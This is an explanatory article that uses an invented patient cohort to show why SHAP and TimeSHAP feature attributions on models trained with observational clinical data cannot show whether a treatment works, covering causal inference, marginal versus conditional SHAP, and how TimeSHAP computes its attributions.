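# Why feature attributions such as SHAP and TimeSHAP cannot show that a treatment works when the clinical data are observational

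## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing what would change it?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of a future outcome, such as death in hospital, from observable characteristics such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and current medications. Researchers build these models from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Most of these records are observational, meaning they come from ordinary care, where doctors and patients chose the treatment instead of having it assigned at random. A modern model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no clinician can follow, so developers often add an explanation method such as SHAP or, for records that stretch over time, TimeSHAP. These methods divide a single prediction among the inputs, and each input's share is called its attribution, or contribution.

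Treatments are often among the model's inputs. When the data are observational, it is unsafe to read a large attribution on a drug as evidence that the drug helped or did harm. Much of the problem comes from the quantity the model estimates, not from SHAP.

### What a prediction model learns

The outcome Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, and X is the list of inputs. The model is trained to estimate the conditional expectation E[Y | X], the average of Y among patients with the same X. Because Y is either 0 or 1, this average is the fraction of those patients who die. A model that gets this fraction right for every X predicts as well as those inputs allow.

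The fraction depends on everything that happened to those patients, including the care they received. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call the result a risk "under current care" when a model leaves treatment out of its inputs. One of their examples is QRISK3, a score that British doctors use when deciding whether to start a patient on statins. It estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its developers ignored statins that people began during those ten years. A low score may therefore mean that a person is healthy, or that similar people soon went on statins. The score is a reasonable forecast in both cases, but the doctor wants to know the risk if this person never takes a statin, which the score does not estimate.

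SHAP and TimeSHAP are post-hoc methods, which means they run on a model that has already been trained. They describe how the inputs moved a particular prediction. People hope to use these descriptions to catch models relying on inappropriate inputs and to discover patterns of scientific interest (Martin and Haufe, 2026, *cc-Shapley*). Both uses draw only on the model and the data behind it. If the model and data do not answer a causal question, attributing the model's predictions to its inputs will not answer it either.

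### Who will die, and whom would the drug save?

We can predict which patients will die under current care by looking at what happened to past patients with similar records. Knowing whether a drug would save them requires comparing the same patients' futures with and without the drug, and at most one of those futures will happen.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl places these questions on different levels, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop. Its sales records can establish that customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled a price, because customers would react to the change and earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions. Pearl concludes that passive observation alone cannot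 answer a question about doing, however large the dataset. In medicine, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *From algorithms to action*, similarly conclude that a model can be highly accurate and still be of no use for choosing a treatment, and that neither more data nor a more flexible algorithm solves this problem.

Prediction is still useful without causal knowledge. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the charge that non-causal models may be futile or harmful. They reply that these models are meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, from inputs that may or may not be causes of it. That seems right. Ward staff deciding whom to watch most closely overnight need to know who is likely to deteriorate, and they can use a good forecast without knowing the causes. The problem arises when someone takes the same forecast as advice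 on treatment.

### An invented cohort

The example below illustrates the difference with 1,000 invented patients. Half are severely ill and half mildly ill, and doctors gave the treatment mostly to the severely ill.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 80 | 20% |
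| All treated | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| All untreated | 500 | 130 | 26% |

With invented patients, we can decide what effect the treatment has. In this example, treated and untreated patients differ before treatment only in how severe their illness is. The treatment works, lowering the risk of death by 10 percentage points among both severe and mild patients. Yet 34% of the treated patients die, compared with 26% of the untreated patients.

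Of the 500 treated patients, 400 were severe, compared with only 100 of the 500 untreated patients. If a model's only input is treatment, its best possible predictions are 34% for a treated patient and 26% for an untreated one, and both are correct as predictions. Someone who learns only that a patient in this cohort received the treatment should become more worried about that patient.

### Potential outcomes and the do-operator

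Statisticians define what "the treatment works" means by giving every patient two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the patient's outcome if treated, and Y(0) is the outcome if untreated. If death is coded as 1 and survival as 0, the effect on that patient, Y(1) − Y(0), is −1 if the treatment saves the patient's life, +1 if it causes death and 0 if it makes no difference. Only one of the two outcomes is ever observed, so the effect on an individual generally cannot be calculated. Researchers therefore study the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], in which both averages are taken over the same patients.

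*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) uses an example of 20 Greek gods to show that a treatment's average effect can differ greatly from the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people. If all 20 received a heart transplant, 10 would die. If none did, 10 would also die. The average effect is therefore zero, although the transplant would kill six gods and save six others. In the example, 13 gods actually receive a transplant and 7 of them die (54%), while 3 of the 7 who don't receive one die (43%). Someone who saw only these death rates would think the operation was dangerous.

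If everyone in the invented cohort were treated, 40% of the 500 severe patients and 10% of the 500 mild patients would die, a total of 250 deaths, or 25%. If nobody were treated, there would be 350 deaths, or 35%. The treatment effect is the difference between these two averages, −10 percentage points.

Pearl's do-operator expresses the same idea in the notation of probability. Let A stand for treatment. E[Y | A = 1] is the average outcome among patients who happened to receive it. E[Y | do(A = 1)] is the average outcome if, in the wording of Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, the treatment were "enforced uniformly over the population", and it equals E[Y(1)]. The first expression describes observing a value of A, and the one with "do" describes setting it. In the cohort they come apart for both values of A:

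| | Observed: E[Y given A] | Set: E[Y given do(A)] |
|---|---|---|
| Treated (A = 1) | 34% | 25% |
| Untreated (A = 0) | 26% | 35% |
| Difference | +8 points | −10 points |

Digital twins are computer models of individual patients. In *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, Vallée (2026) writes that a model that learns mainly from observational data may capture the prognosis of the patients who historically received a treatment rather than the effect of giving it.

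When deciding on treatment, it is more useful to know a patient's risks with and without it than only the difference between them. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, a patient whose risk without treatment is already low may reasonably decline it, whatever the size of the effect. For example, a treatment might lower a severe patient's risk from 50% to 40% and a mild patient's from 20% to 10%. The reduction is 10 percentage points for both, but the two patients could still choose differently, especially if the treatment has unpleasant side effects.

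### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, with no chain of arrows leading back to its starting point. The diagram for the cohort has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → death, and treatment → death. Setting the treatment with the do-operator erases every arrow that points into it. Severity then no longer influences who gets treated, and the other two arrows remain.

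In a causal diagram, an arrow between two variables means only that one may influence the other. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct influence. *Causal evidence in health decision making* adds that a diagram should show the process that produced the data, including any variables missing from the records.

Three positions in a diagram matter for everything that follows.

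A **confounder** is a common cause of treatment and outcome. For example, an earlier diagnosis of hypertension leads doctors to prescribe blood-pressure-lowering drugs and is associated with a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome. Severity in the cohort is another example.

A **mediator** is a variable through which a treatment or exposure acts on the outcome. For example, smoking causes respiratory disease, which makes death from COVID-19 more likely. An analysis that compares smokers and non-smokers with the same respiratory health leaves out part of the harm that smoking does.

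A **collider** is a variable with two causes that become associated when the variable is held fixed. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the general population, but either can bring a person to the clinic. Looking only at the clinic's patients holds attendance fixed. Among them, people without an ear infection are more likely than those with one to have a throat infection, because something else must have brought them there.

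So how an analyst should handle a variable depends on its causal role. To estimate the full effect of a treatment, the analyst should compare patients with the same value of a confounder, but should not do this with a mediator. Both are associated with the treatment and the outcome, so they can look identical in the data, and the analyst needs outside knowledge of what causes what to tell them apart. Pearl argues from this that no purely statistical definition of confounding can succeed.

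### When observational data can answer a causal question

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are alike on average before treatment begins, and comparing their outcomes estimates the effect. Analysts can sometimes estimate the effect from observational data too. Hernán and Robins set out three conditions under which an analyst may treat an observational study as if it had randomised patients within groups of similar people.

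**The groups must be comparable given the measured covariates**, the patient characteristics on record. This condition is called conditional exchangeability. Treated and untreated patients in the cohort are not comparable as a whole. Without treatment, 220 of the 500 treated patients (44%) would have died, compared with 26% of those who really were untreated. The groups are comparable among severe patients and among mild patients, but only by assumption in this example. Comparability isn't guaranteed in real records. Hernán and Robins imagine surgeons who prefer to give donor hearts to non-smokers, in a study that never recorded smoking. Adjusting for the severity of heart disease would not remove the difference in smoking between the groups. No test on the data can confirm that the condition holds, because it concerns what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, which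 nobody observed.

**Every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated**, a condition called positivity. The cohort meets it because severe patients have an 80% chance of treatment and mild patients a 20% chance. If doctors had treated all 500 severe patients, the records would contain nothing about severe patients without treatment. The data can at least help check for this problem, since an empty group is often visible in a simple count.

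**The treatment must be well defined**, so that a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment in question. This requirement is usually called consistency. "Heart transplant" may cover surgeons of very different skill and several regimes of aftercare, and if these lead to different results, transplantation has no single effect. The effects of conditions such as obesity are even harder to define, because these are states and not actions that a doctor can take.

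When all three conditions hold, and S stands for the measured covariates, the interventional average follows from quantities that the records do contain:

E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σₛ E[Y | A = a, S = s] × P(S = s)

The formula averages the risk under treatment a across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. With treatment, this gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, the figure in the right-hand column above. Without treatment, it gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%. This last figure relies on the 100 untreated severe patients to estimate how the 400 treated severe patients would have fared without treatment, because the records contain no other evidence about that.

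A prediction model whose inputs are treatment and severity estimates the terms E[Y | A = a, S = s]. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* allows switching the treatment input on and off and reading the change in predicted risk as an effect, provided the requirements of causal inference hold. In the cohort, switching treatment on lowers the predicted risk by 10 points if the model includes severity, but raises it by 8 points if severity is left out. Both models give the correct risk for their inputs, so checking their predictions against the death records would not show which change is the treatment effect.

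## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

A model of the invented cohort that includes both severity and treatment predicts the risk of death as

f = 0.20 + 0.30 × severe − 0.10 × treated

where each input is 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it does not. For a severe patient who received the treatment, the prediction is 0.40. The average prediction across the 1,000 patients is 0.30, so this patient is 0.10 above average. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides that 0.10 between severity and treatment. Nobody needs SHAP to understand a model this simple, but that makes it a good test, because we already know that treatment lowers every patient's risk by 0.10.

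*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs using a method from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how players who cooperate in a game should share their winnings. Other researchers had already explained individual predictions this way, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Lundberg and Lee contributed a framework that unites six existing explanation methods, a proof that Shapley's division is the only one with certain properties, and a faster way to compute it.

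### The Shapley value

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Any group of employees that might come is called a coalition. The value an employee adds to a coalition is the profit it makes with that employee minus the profit it makes without them. This value depends on who is already there, since a second accountant usually adds less than the first. Shapley's method therefore has the employees arrive one at a time and averages what each adds on arrival over every possible order.

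In SHAP, the inputs take the place of the employees. A coalition K is a set of inputs that SHAP keeps at the patient's own values while it replaces the rest. The coalition's value, v(K), is the model's average prediction under those replacements. The contribution of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! × (d − |K| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, |K| is the number in the coalition K, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of all d! orders in which the members of K come first, then i, then everything else. The second bracket is the added value. With two inputs there are two orders, so an input's contribution is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for joining an empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the other inputs alone, and 1/3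 for joining both.

The order can matter a great deal. Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a contribution of 1, and these add up to the score of 2. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and in one about prize money, and the answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with two other methods. This is some evidence that the division seems fair to people who know the formula behind the score, but not that the formula describes a disease correctly.

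### What Lundberg and Lee proved

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that start from a base value and add one number for each input. They proved that, for a given way of valuing coalitions, only Shapley values have all of three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** an input that was missing to begin with gets a contribution of zero.
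- **Consistency:** if someone changes the model so that an input adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its contribution does not fall.

SHAP's base value is the average prediction, which is the value of the empty coalition. It follows that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − E[f(X)]

so for the severe treated patient the two contributions must add up to 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Many other divisions would also add up to 0.10. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an earlier method for decision trees. Their total is always right, but because the method does not average over all orders, it violates consistency.

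All three properties in this proof concern the model's predictions, and no patient's actual outcome enters the calculation after training. The proof also takes the coalition values as given. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out that the properties hold for those values but not necessarily for the model itself. An input that makes no difference to the model can still change a coalition's value, depending on how SHAP fills in the absent inputs.

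### How to fill in the absent inputs

Most models cannot make a prediction when some inputs are missing. To find the value of a coalition that contains only severity, SHAP has to fill in substitute values for treatment. These substitute values are called the background.

One option is to set every absent input to zero, but zero can be arbitrary. Chen and Covert's survey describes a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the developers code men as 0, a man's gender gets a contribution of zero. If they code men as 1 and adjust the model so that it makes the same predictions, the contribution is −10.

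Most analysts therefore average over many background patients, and there are two common ways to choose them. Let xₖ stand for the patient's values of the inputs in the coalition, and Xᵣ for the inputs that SHAP replaces.

**Marginal SHAP** draws the replacements from the whole population, whatever the values it has kept:

v(K) = E[ f(xₖ, Xᵣ) ]

**Conditional SHAP** draws them only from patients who share the values it has kept:

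v(K) = E[ f(xₖ, Xᵣ) | Xₖ = xₖ ]

The marginal version is often called "interventional" in software. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula, but found it hard to compute and proposed treating the inputs as independent, which turns it into the marginal formula. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent, but the inputs in patient records rarely are, since doctors choose treatments in response to the patient's condition.

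The marginal version is easy to estimate. The analyst takes a sample of background patients, overwrites the inputs in the coalition with the values of the patient in question, runs the model on each altered record and averages the predictions. The conditional version requires background patients who match that patient on every input in the coalition, and there may be almost none. Chen and colleagues note that a dataset may contain only one person who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Analysts can accept near matches or train a second model to estimate the averages, but the accuracy of these estimates is hard to check.

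### The cohort under both rules

The cohort has only two inputs, so we can calculate both versions exactly. For the severe treated patient, the four coalitions have these values:

| Inputs kept | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Treatment only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Severity only | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When only treatment is in the coalition, marginal SHAP marks all 1,000 patients as treated and keeps their severity unchanged. The severe half then have a prediction of 0.40 and the rest 0.10, for an average of 0.25. Conditional SHAP averages over only the 500 patients who actually received the treatment. Of these, 400 are severe, so the average is 0.34.

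When only severity is in the coalition, marginal SHAP sets every patient to severe and leaves half of them treated, which gives an average prediction of 0.45. Conditional SHAP averages over only the 500 severe patients, 80% of whom were treated, which gives 0.42.

Subtracting one coalition's value from another's gives what each input adds:

| | Added when first | Added when second | Contribution |
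|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, marginal | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Treatment, marginal | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Severity, conditional | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Treatment, conditional | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP divide the same 0.10 and explain the same correct model, but marginal SHAP gives treatment a negative attribution and conditional SHAP gives it a small positive one. A clinician who saw only one of the two charts could not tell that the sign depended on a software setting.

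The positive sign comes from the order in which treatment enters first. Marking patients as treated would, by itself, lower the average prediction from 0.30 to 0.25. But treated patients are also more likely to be severe cases, which adds 0.09 and brings the average to 0.34. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose reporting these two parts separately. That would help here, because +0.01 is the sum of two larger parts that nearly cancel.

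The conditional contribution also varies between patients who benefit equally from the treatment. A treated patient with a mild case has a prediction of 0.10, and the same calculation gives the treatment a contribution of −0.02 instead of +0.01. The treatment effect is −0.10 for both patients.

Marginal SHAP gives the correct direction in this example, but −0.05 is only half the effect. In a linear model, an input's marginal contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Half of the cohort received the treatment, so a treated patient's contribution is −0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.05. In a hospital that treated 90% of its patients, the same model would give −0.10 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.01. The drug would work just as well there but look less important because nearly everyone was taking it.

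Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, make a similar point with a model that adds a cholesterol measure to a blood sugar measure. Both measures have a coefficient of 1, and the example patient has a value of 0 on both. SHAP assigns −0.5 to cholesterol and −1.5 to blood sugar because the patient's blood sugar is further from the population average than their cholesterol is.

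### Credit for an input the model does not use

Under the conditional rule, even an input with no influence on the prediction can receive a contribution. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that has two inputs and returns the first one unchanged, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. For a case in which both are 1, the coalition values are as follows:

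| Inputs kept | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The model does not use the second input, so under the marginal rule that input's contribution is zero. Under the conditional rule, keeping the second input at 1 restricts the background to cases in which the first is also 1, which raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1. The second input therefore adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.25.

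The same thing happens with real health data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so marginal SHAP gave it no credit. When they included BMI among the variables to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit, because BMI correlates with inputs the model does use.

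They see this as useful when a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from a model but keeps inputs that stand in for it, because conditional SHAP can help reveal the substitution. But a non-zero conditional contribution for a treatment does not establish that the model uses the treatment, let alone that the treatment affects the patient.

### Which rule should an analyst use?

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal SHAP is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the real characteristics those inputs record affect one another. Rozenfeld agrees, and objects that conditional SHAP in effect treats any two correlated inputs as if each influenced the other.

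Marginal SHAP can create records that no real patient could have. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs are age and whether someone has a driving licence, and drawing the two separately produces licensed drivers who are too young to drive. In medicine, Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, point out that nobody's BMI can change while their height and weight stay the same. The model has never been trained on such records, so its predictions for them may be erratic, and marginal SHAP includes those predictions in its averages.

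This problem arises for treatments when positivity fails. If doctors had treated every severe patient, marginal SHAP would still use the model's predicted risk for severe patients without treatment, even though the data would contain no outcomes for such patients.

Chen and Janizek argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, which used a model of loan defaults, they changed applicants' inputs to average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, as expected if the aim is to change the model's prediction.

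In the second experiment, the researchers took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For the sparse model they trained, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. This is encouraging for finding candidates to test in the laboratory. But the researchers generated the response from the measured genes plus random noise, so no unmeasured cause could affect both a gene and the response. In records of treatments that doctors chose, an unmeasured cause could affect both the treatment and the outcome.

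Michiels and colleagues compare two models. One, used in a court, predicts reoffending from a person's criminal history and does not use race, though the two are correlated. They think the explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model does not use it. The other, used in a hospital, predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and does not use obesity. They would give obesity some credit here, because losing weight might lower the patient's heart rate.

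The advice to lose weight in the hospital example, though, comes from medical knowledge about obesity, which the SHAP calculation does not use. Conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit even if a third factor caused both obesity and a high heart rate, and losing weight had no effect on the heart.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues go further and argue that analysts answer a different clinical question with each source of replacement values, so they should choose the question first. For treatment in the cohort, the marginal question is how much the predicted risk changes, on average, when we replace a randomly chosen patient's treatment with that of the patient we want to explain. We may or may not have already replaced the random patient's severity in the same way.

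The conditional question compares groups of patients as they are. It asks how the average prediction for patients who received the same treatment as this patient differs from the average for patients in general, first across all patients and then only among those with the same severity as this patient. The differences show what we can infer about predicted risk from knowing the treatment, including what we can infer from it about how ill the patient was.

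Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend the marginal version for checking whether a model responds directly to a sensitive characteristic such as sex. They warn that a model may respond to sex even when sex gets a contribution of zero, as it always does in an all-male population. For justifying a clinical decision, they prefer variants of SHAP that use a causal diagram, if someone knows enough to draw one.

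I find their argument more useful than the dispute over which version is correct, because it requires the analyst to state what the number is for. It also shows that neither version measures the treatment effect, since both compare only predictions.

### Computing the contributions

The number of coalitions doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs produce more than a million coalitions, and SHAP must run the model on many background patients for each coalition. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty inputs, so analysts usually use a shortcut.

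Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, KernelSHAP, works with any model. It turns the problem into a weighted linear regression:

1. Choose a set of coalitions, at random if there are too many to use them all.
2. Write each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every input that it contains.
3. Estimate the coalition's value by filling in the absent inputs from background patients and averaging the model's predictions.
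4. Give the coalition the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, |K|) × |K| × (d − |K|)], where C(d, |K|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the coalitions' values from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the contributions.

The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. A coalition of one input out of ten has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The regression must therefore match the values of those two coalitions exactly, so the contributions always add up to the prediction minus the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

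We can check this on the cohort with the conditional values. The value for severity alone is 0.12 above the average prediction and the value for treatment alone is 0.04 above it, a total of 0.16. The contributions have to add up to 0.10, so the regression must reduce the total by 0.06. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the squared error is smallest when 0.03 is taken off each. That leaves +0.09 for severity and +0.01 for treatment, as before.

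KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal rule in the third step. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) reports that this step takes most of the computing time, and that estimates improve when the same coalition is never drawn twice. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes another common method, which is to draw coalitions with probabilities set by their weights and then fit an unweighted regression. Because the coalitions are a random sample, two runs can give somewhat different contributions. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 survey, ask users to report whether their estimates converged, and which filling rule and background they used.

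TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees, which are common in work with patient records. It uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through the coalitions one by one. One version calculates marginal SHAP exactly for a given set of background patients. The other, called path-dependent, approximates conditional SHAP by following both branches whenever a tree splits on an absent input and weighting them by how many training patients went each way.

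The approximation can depend on the order of the tree's splits. If the cohort's model is written as a tree that splits on severity and then on treatment, path-dependent TreeSHAP attributes −0.035 to treatment for the severe treated patient. If the tree splits on treatment first, the attribution is −0.005. Both trees make the same prediction for every patient, and exact conditional SHAP attributes +0.01 to treatment in both.

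Some approximations for neural networks use the network's internal structure. DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through the network, one layer at a time. GradientSHAP measures how sensitive the prediction is to each input at points along a straight line between a background patient and the patient in question. It multiplies each sensitivity by the difference between the two patients' values for that input, then averages over many background patients.

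### From contributions to an importance ranking

Clinical papers often present SHAP as a bar chart that ranks a model's inputs by importance. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines an input's importance as the mean absolute value of its contributions over all the patients supplied. For m patients, the importance of input j is

Iⱼ = (1/m) × ( |φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₘⱼ| )

where φ₁ⱼ is the contribution of input j for the first patient, and so on. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but it also removes the direction. In the cohort, marginal SHAP gives treatment −0.05 for every treated patient and +0.05 for every untreated one, so its importance is 0.05. Severity scores 0.15. If the treatment raised the risk of death by 10 percentage points instead of lowering it, the signs would all switch and its importance would still be 0.05. The bar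 chart would look the same for a drug that saved lives and a drug that killed.

Restoring the direction is not always simple. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that an input can outrank another yet have no overall direction, for instance when the prediction rises at both extremes of the input's range. Blood potassium is a plausible example, since very low and very high levels are both dangerous. They add that a ranking alone does not show how uncertain or stable an input's direction is. An average also cannot distinguish an input that slightly affects every patient's prediction from one that greatly affects the predictions for a few.

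A model can also depend on an input that SHAP ranks low. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that clearly depends on an input whose marginal SHAP contribution is zero at every point in the data. They did this by choosing the function's values for combinations of inputs that never occur in the data but that marginal SHAP still uses. They designed the example to make the method fail, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the contributions, because a small average then does justify dropping an input.

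More commonly, related inputs share the credit. Liu and Ungar trained models to predict survival from an older US health survey that recorded systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure, which is the difference between the two. With all three included, each ranked below a measure of poverty. When they kept only pulse pressure, it became the third most important input, and when they combined the three into one, blood pressure ranked behind only age and gender. A treatment could rank lower for the same reason if several overlapping inputs described it, such as the drug's name, its dose and the number of days the patient took it.

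## How does TimeSHAP assign credit across a patient's record?

An intensive-care record contains a set of values for the same inputs for each hour. Many models for such records are recurrent neural networks, which process the record one step at a time. At each step, the network combines the new measurements with its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the earlier steps. It uses the result to make a prediction and update the hidden state. Two common designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU).

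An analyst may want to know what in a patient's record mattered to the model and when. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapts KernelSHAP, the regression shortcut for estimating SHAP contributions, to answer both questions. It can divide a prediction among features, events (everything recorded at one time step) or cells (one feature at one time step).

### Why the latest measurements are not enough

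Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapsed six hours ago and has since returned to normal. A recurrent model may still predict a high risk because its hidden state carries information about the collapse. If an analyst applies KernelSHAP only to this hour's measurements, the hidden state stays the same in every coalition, so the collapse raises the base value but appears in none of the contributions. The chart could then show normal blood pressure lowering the predicted risk without showing why that risk is high.

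Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) explained a children's intensive-care model this way in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*. Another option is to treat the hidden state as one extra input, but this gives the past a single share of the prediction, so the collapse's share cannot be separated from that of everything else that happened before this hour. TimeSHAP instead alters inputs anywhere in the sequence and runs the model on the altered sequence, so the hidden state changes too.

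### Switching off rows, columns and cells

TimeSHAP treats the record as a matrix X, with a row for each feature and a column for each event. The background is a matrix B of the same size. Every entry in a row of B is that feature's average value in the training data, so the background is the same for every event.

To switch something off, TimeSHAP replaces the patient's values with the matching values from B. Let z be a list with a 1 for everything in the coalition and a 0 for everything outside it, and let D be a matrix with z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The altered record is then

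Features: h(z) = D X + (I − D) B

Events: h(z) = X D + B (I − D)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by D on the left selects rows, and multiplying on the right selects columns. For cells, z becomes a whole matrix Z of ones and zeros:

Cells: h(Z) = X ⊙ Z + B ⊙ (J − Z)

Here J is a matrix of ones, and ⊙ means multiplying each entry by the entry in the same position.

In this invented example, a three-hour record has two features, a drug (1 if the patient received it that hour, 0 if not) and the heart rate. In the training data, patients received the drug in 30% of hours and had an average heart rate of 90.

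| What is switched off | Drug in hours 1, 2, 3 | Heart rate in hours 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 1 | 95, 110, 130 |
| The drug | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 95, 110, 130 |
| Hour 3 | 0, 1, 0.3 | 95, 110, 90 |
| The drug in hour 3 | 0, 1, 0.3 | 95, 110, 130 |
| Everything | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 90, 90, 90 |

TimeSHAP runs the model on many copies of a patient's record, with different parts replaced by average values, and then fits the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. Its base value is the prediction for one artificial patient who is average in every respect at every hour, whereas SHAP normally uses the average prediction across real patients. If a model predicts danger when blood potassium is very low or very high, it will predict less danger for the artificial patient, whose potassium is average, than it does on average for real patients.

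The feature contributions and the event contributions each add up to f(X) − f(B), so adding a drug's contribution to an hour's contribution would count part of the prediction twice. The drug's contribution covers the whole stay, including hours when the patient did not receive it. An hour's contribution covers everything recorded in that hour. If doctors start a drug in the same hour that the patient's blood pressure falls, the event contribution combines the two, and only the cell contributions can separate them.

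### Pruning the older events

Hospital stays can last for hundreds of hours, which makes far too many coalitions. TimeSHAP therefore looks for a stretch of older events that it can treat as a single input:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, with all the older events in one group.
2. Run the model with both parts off, with only the older events on, with only the recent part on, and with both on.
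3. Calculate the older group's Shapley value from these four predictions.
4. If its absolute value is below a chosen tolerance, merge the older events into one input and stop. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

In an invented case, the model predicts a risk of 0.10 with no events kept, 0.12 with only the older events, 0.35 with only the latest event and 0.45 with both. The older events raise the predicted risk by 0.02 when added first and by 0.10 when added second, so their average contribution is 0.06. The latest event raises it by 0.25 when added first and by 0.33 when added second, so its average contribution is 0.29. The two contributions sum to 0.35, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.45.

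Bento and colleagues mostly used a tolerance of 0.025. Because 0.06 exceeds this, TimeSHAP would not merge the older events at this split. It would move the most recent of them into the other group and repeat the test. The older events in this example matter mostly in combination with the latest one, as might happen if a model gave little weight to an old infection until the patient's blood pressure fell.

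Pruning can greatly reduce the number of event coalitions. A 48-hour record with one event per hour has about 281 trillion. If TimeSHAP can merge the oldest 40 hours into one input, the remaining nine inputs have only 512. Finding the split takes little computation, because each attempt needs only four coalitions.

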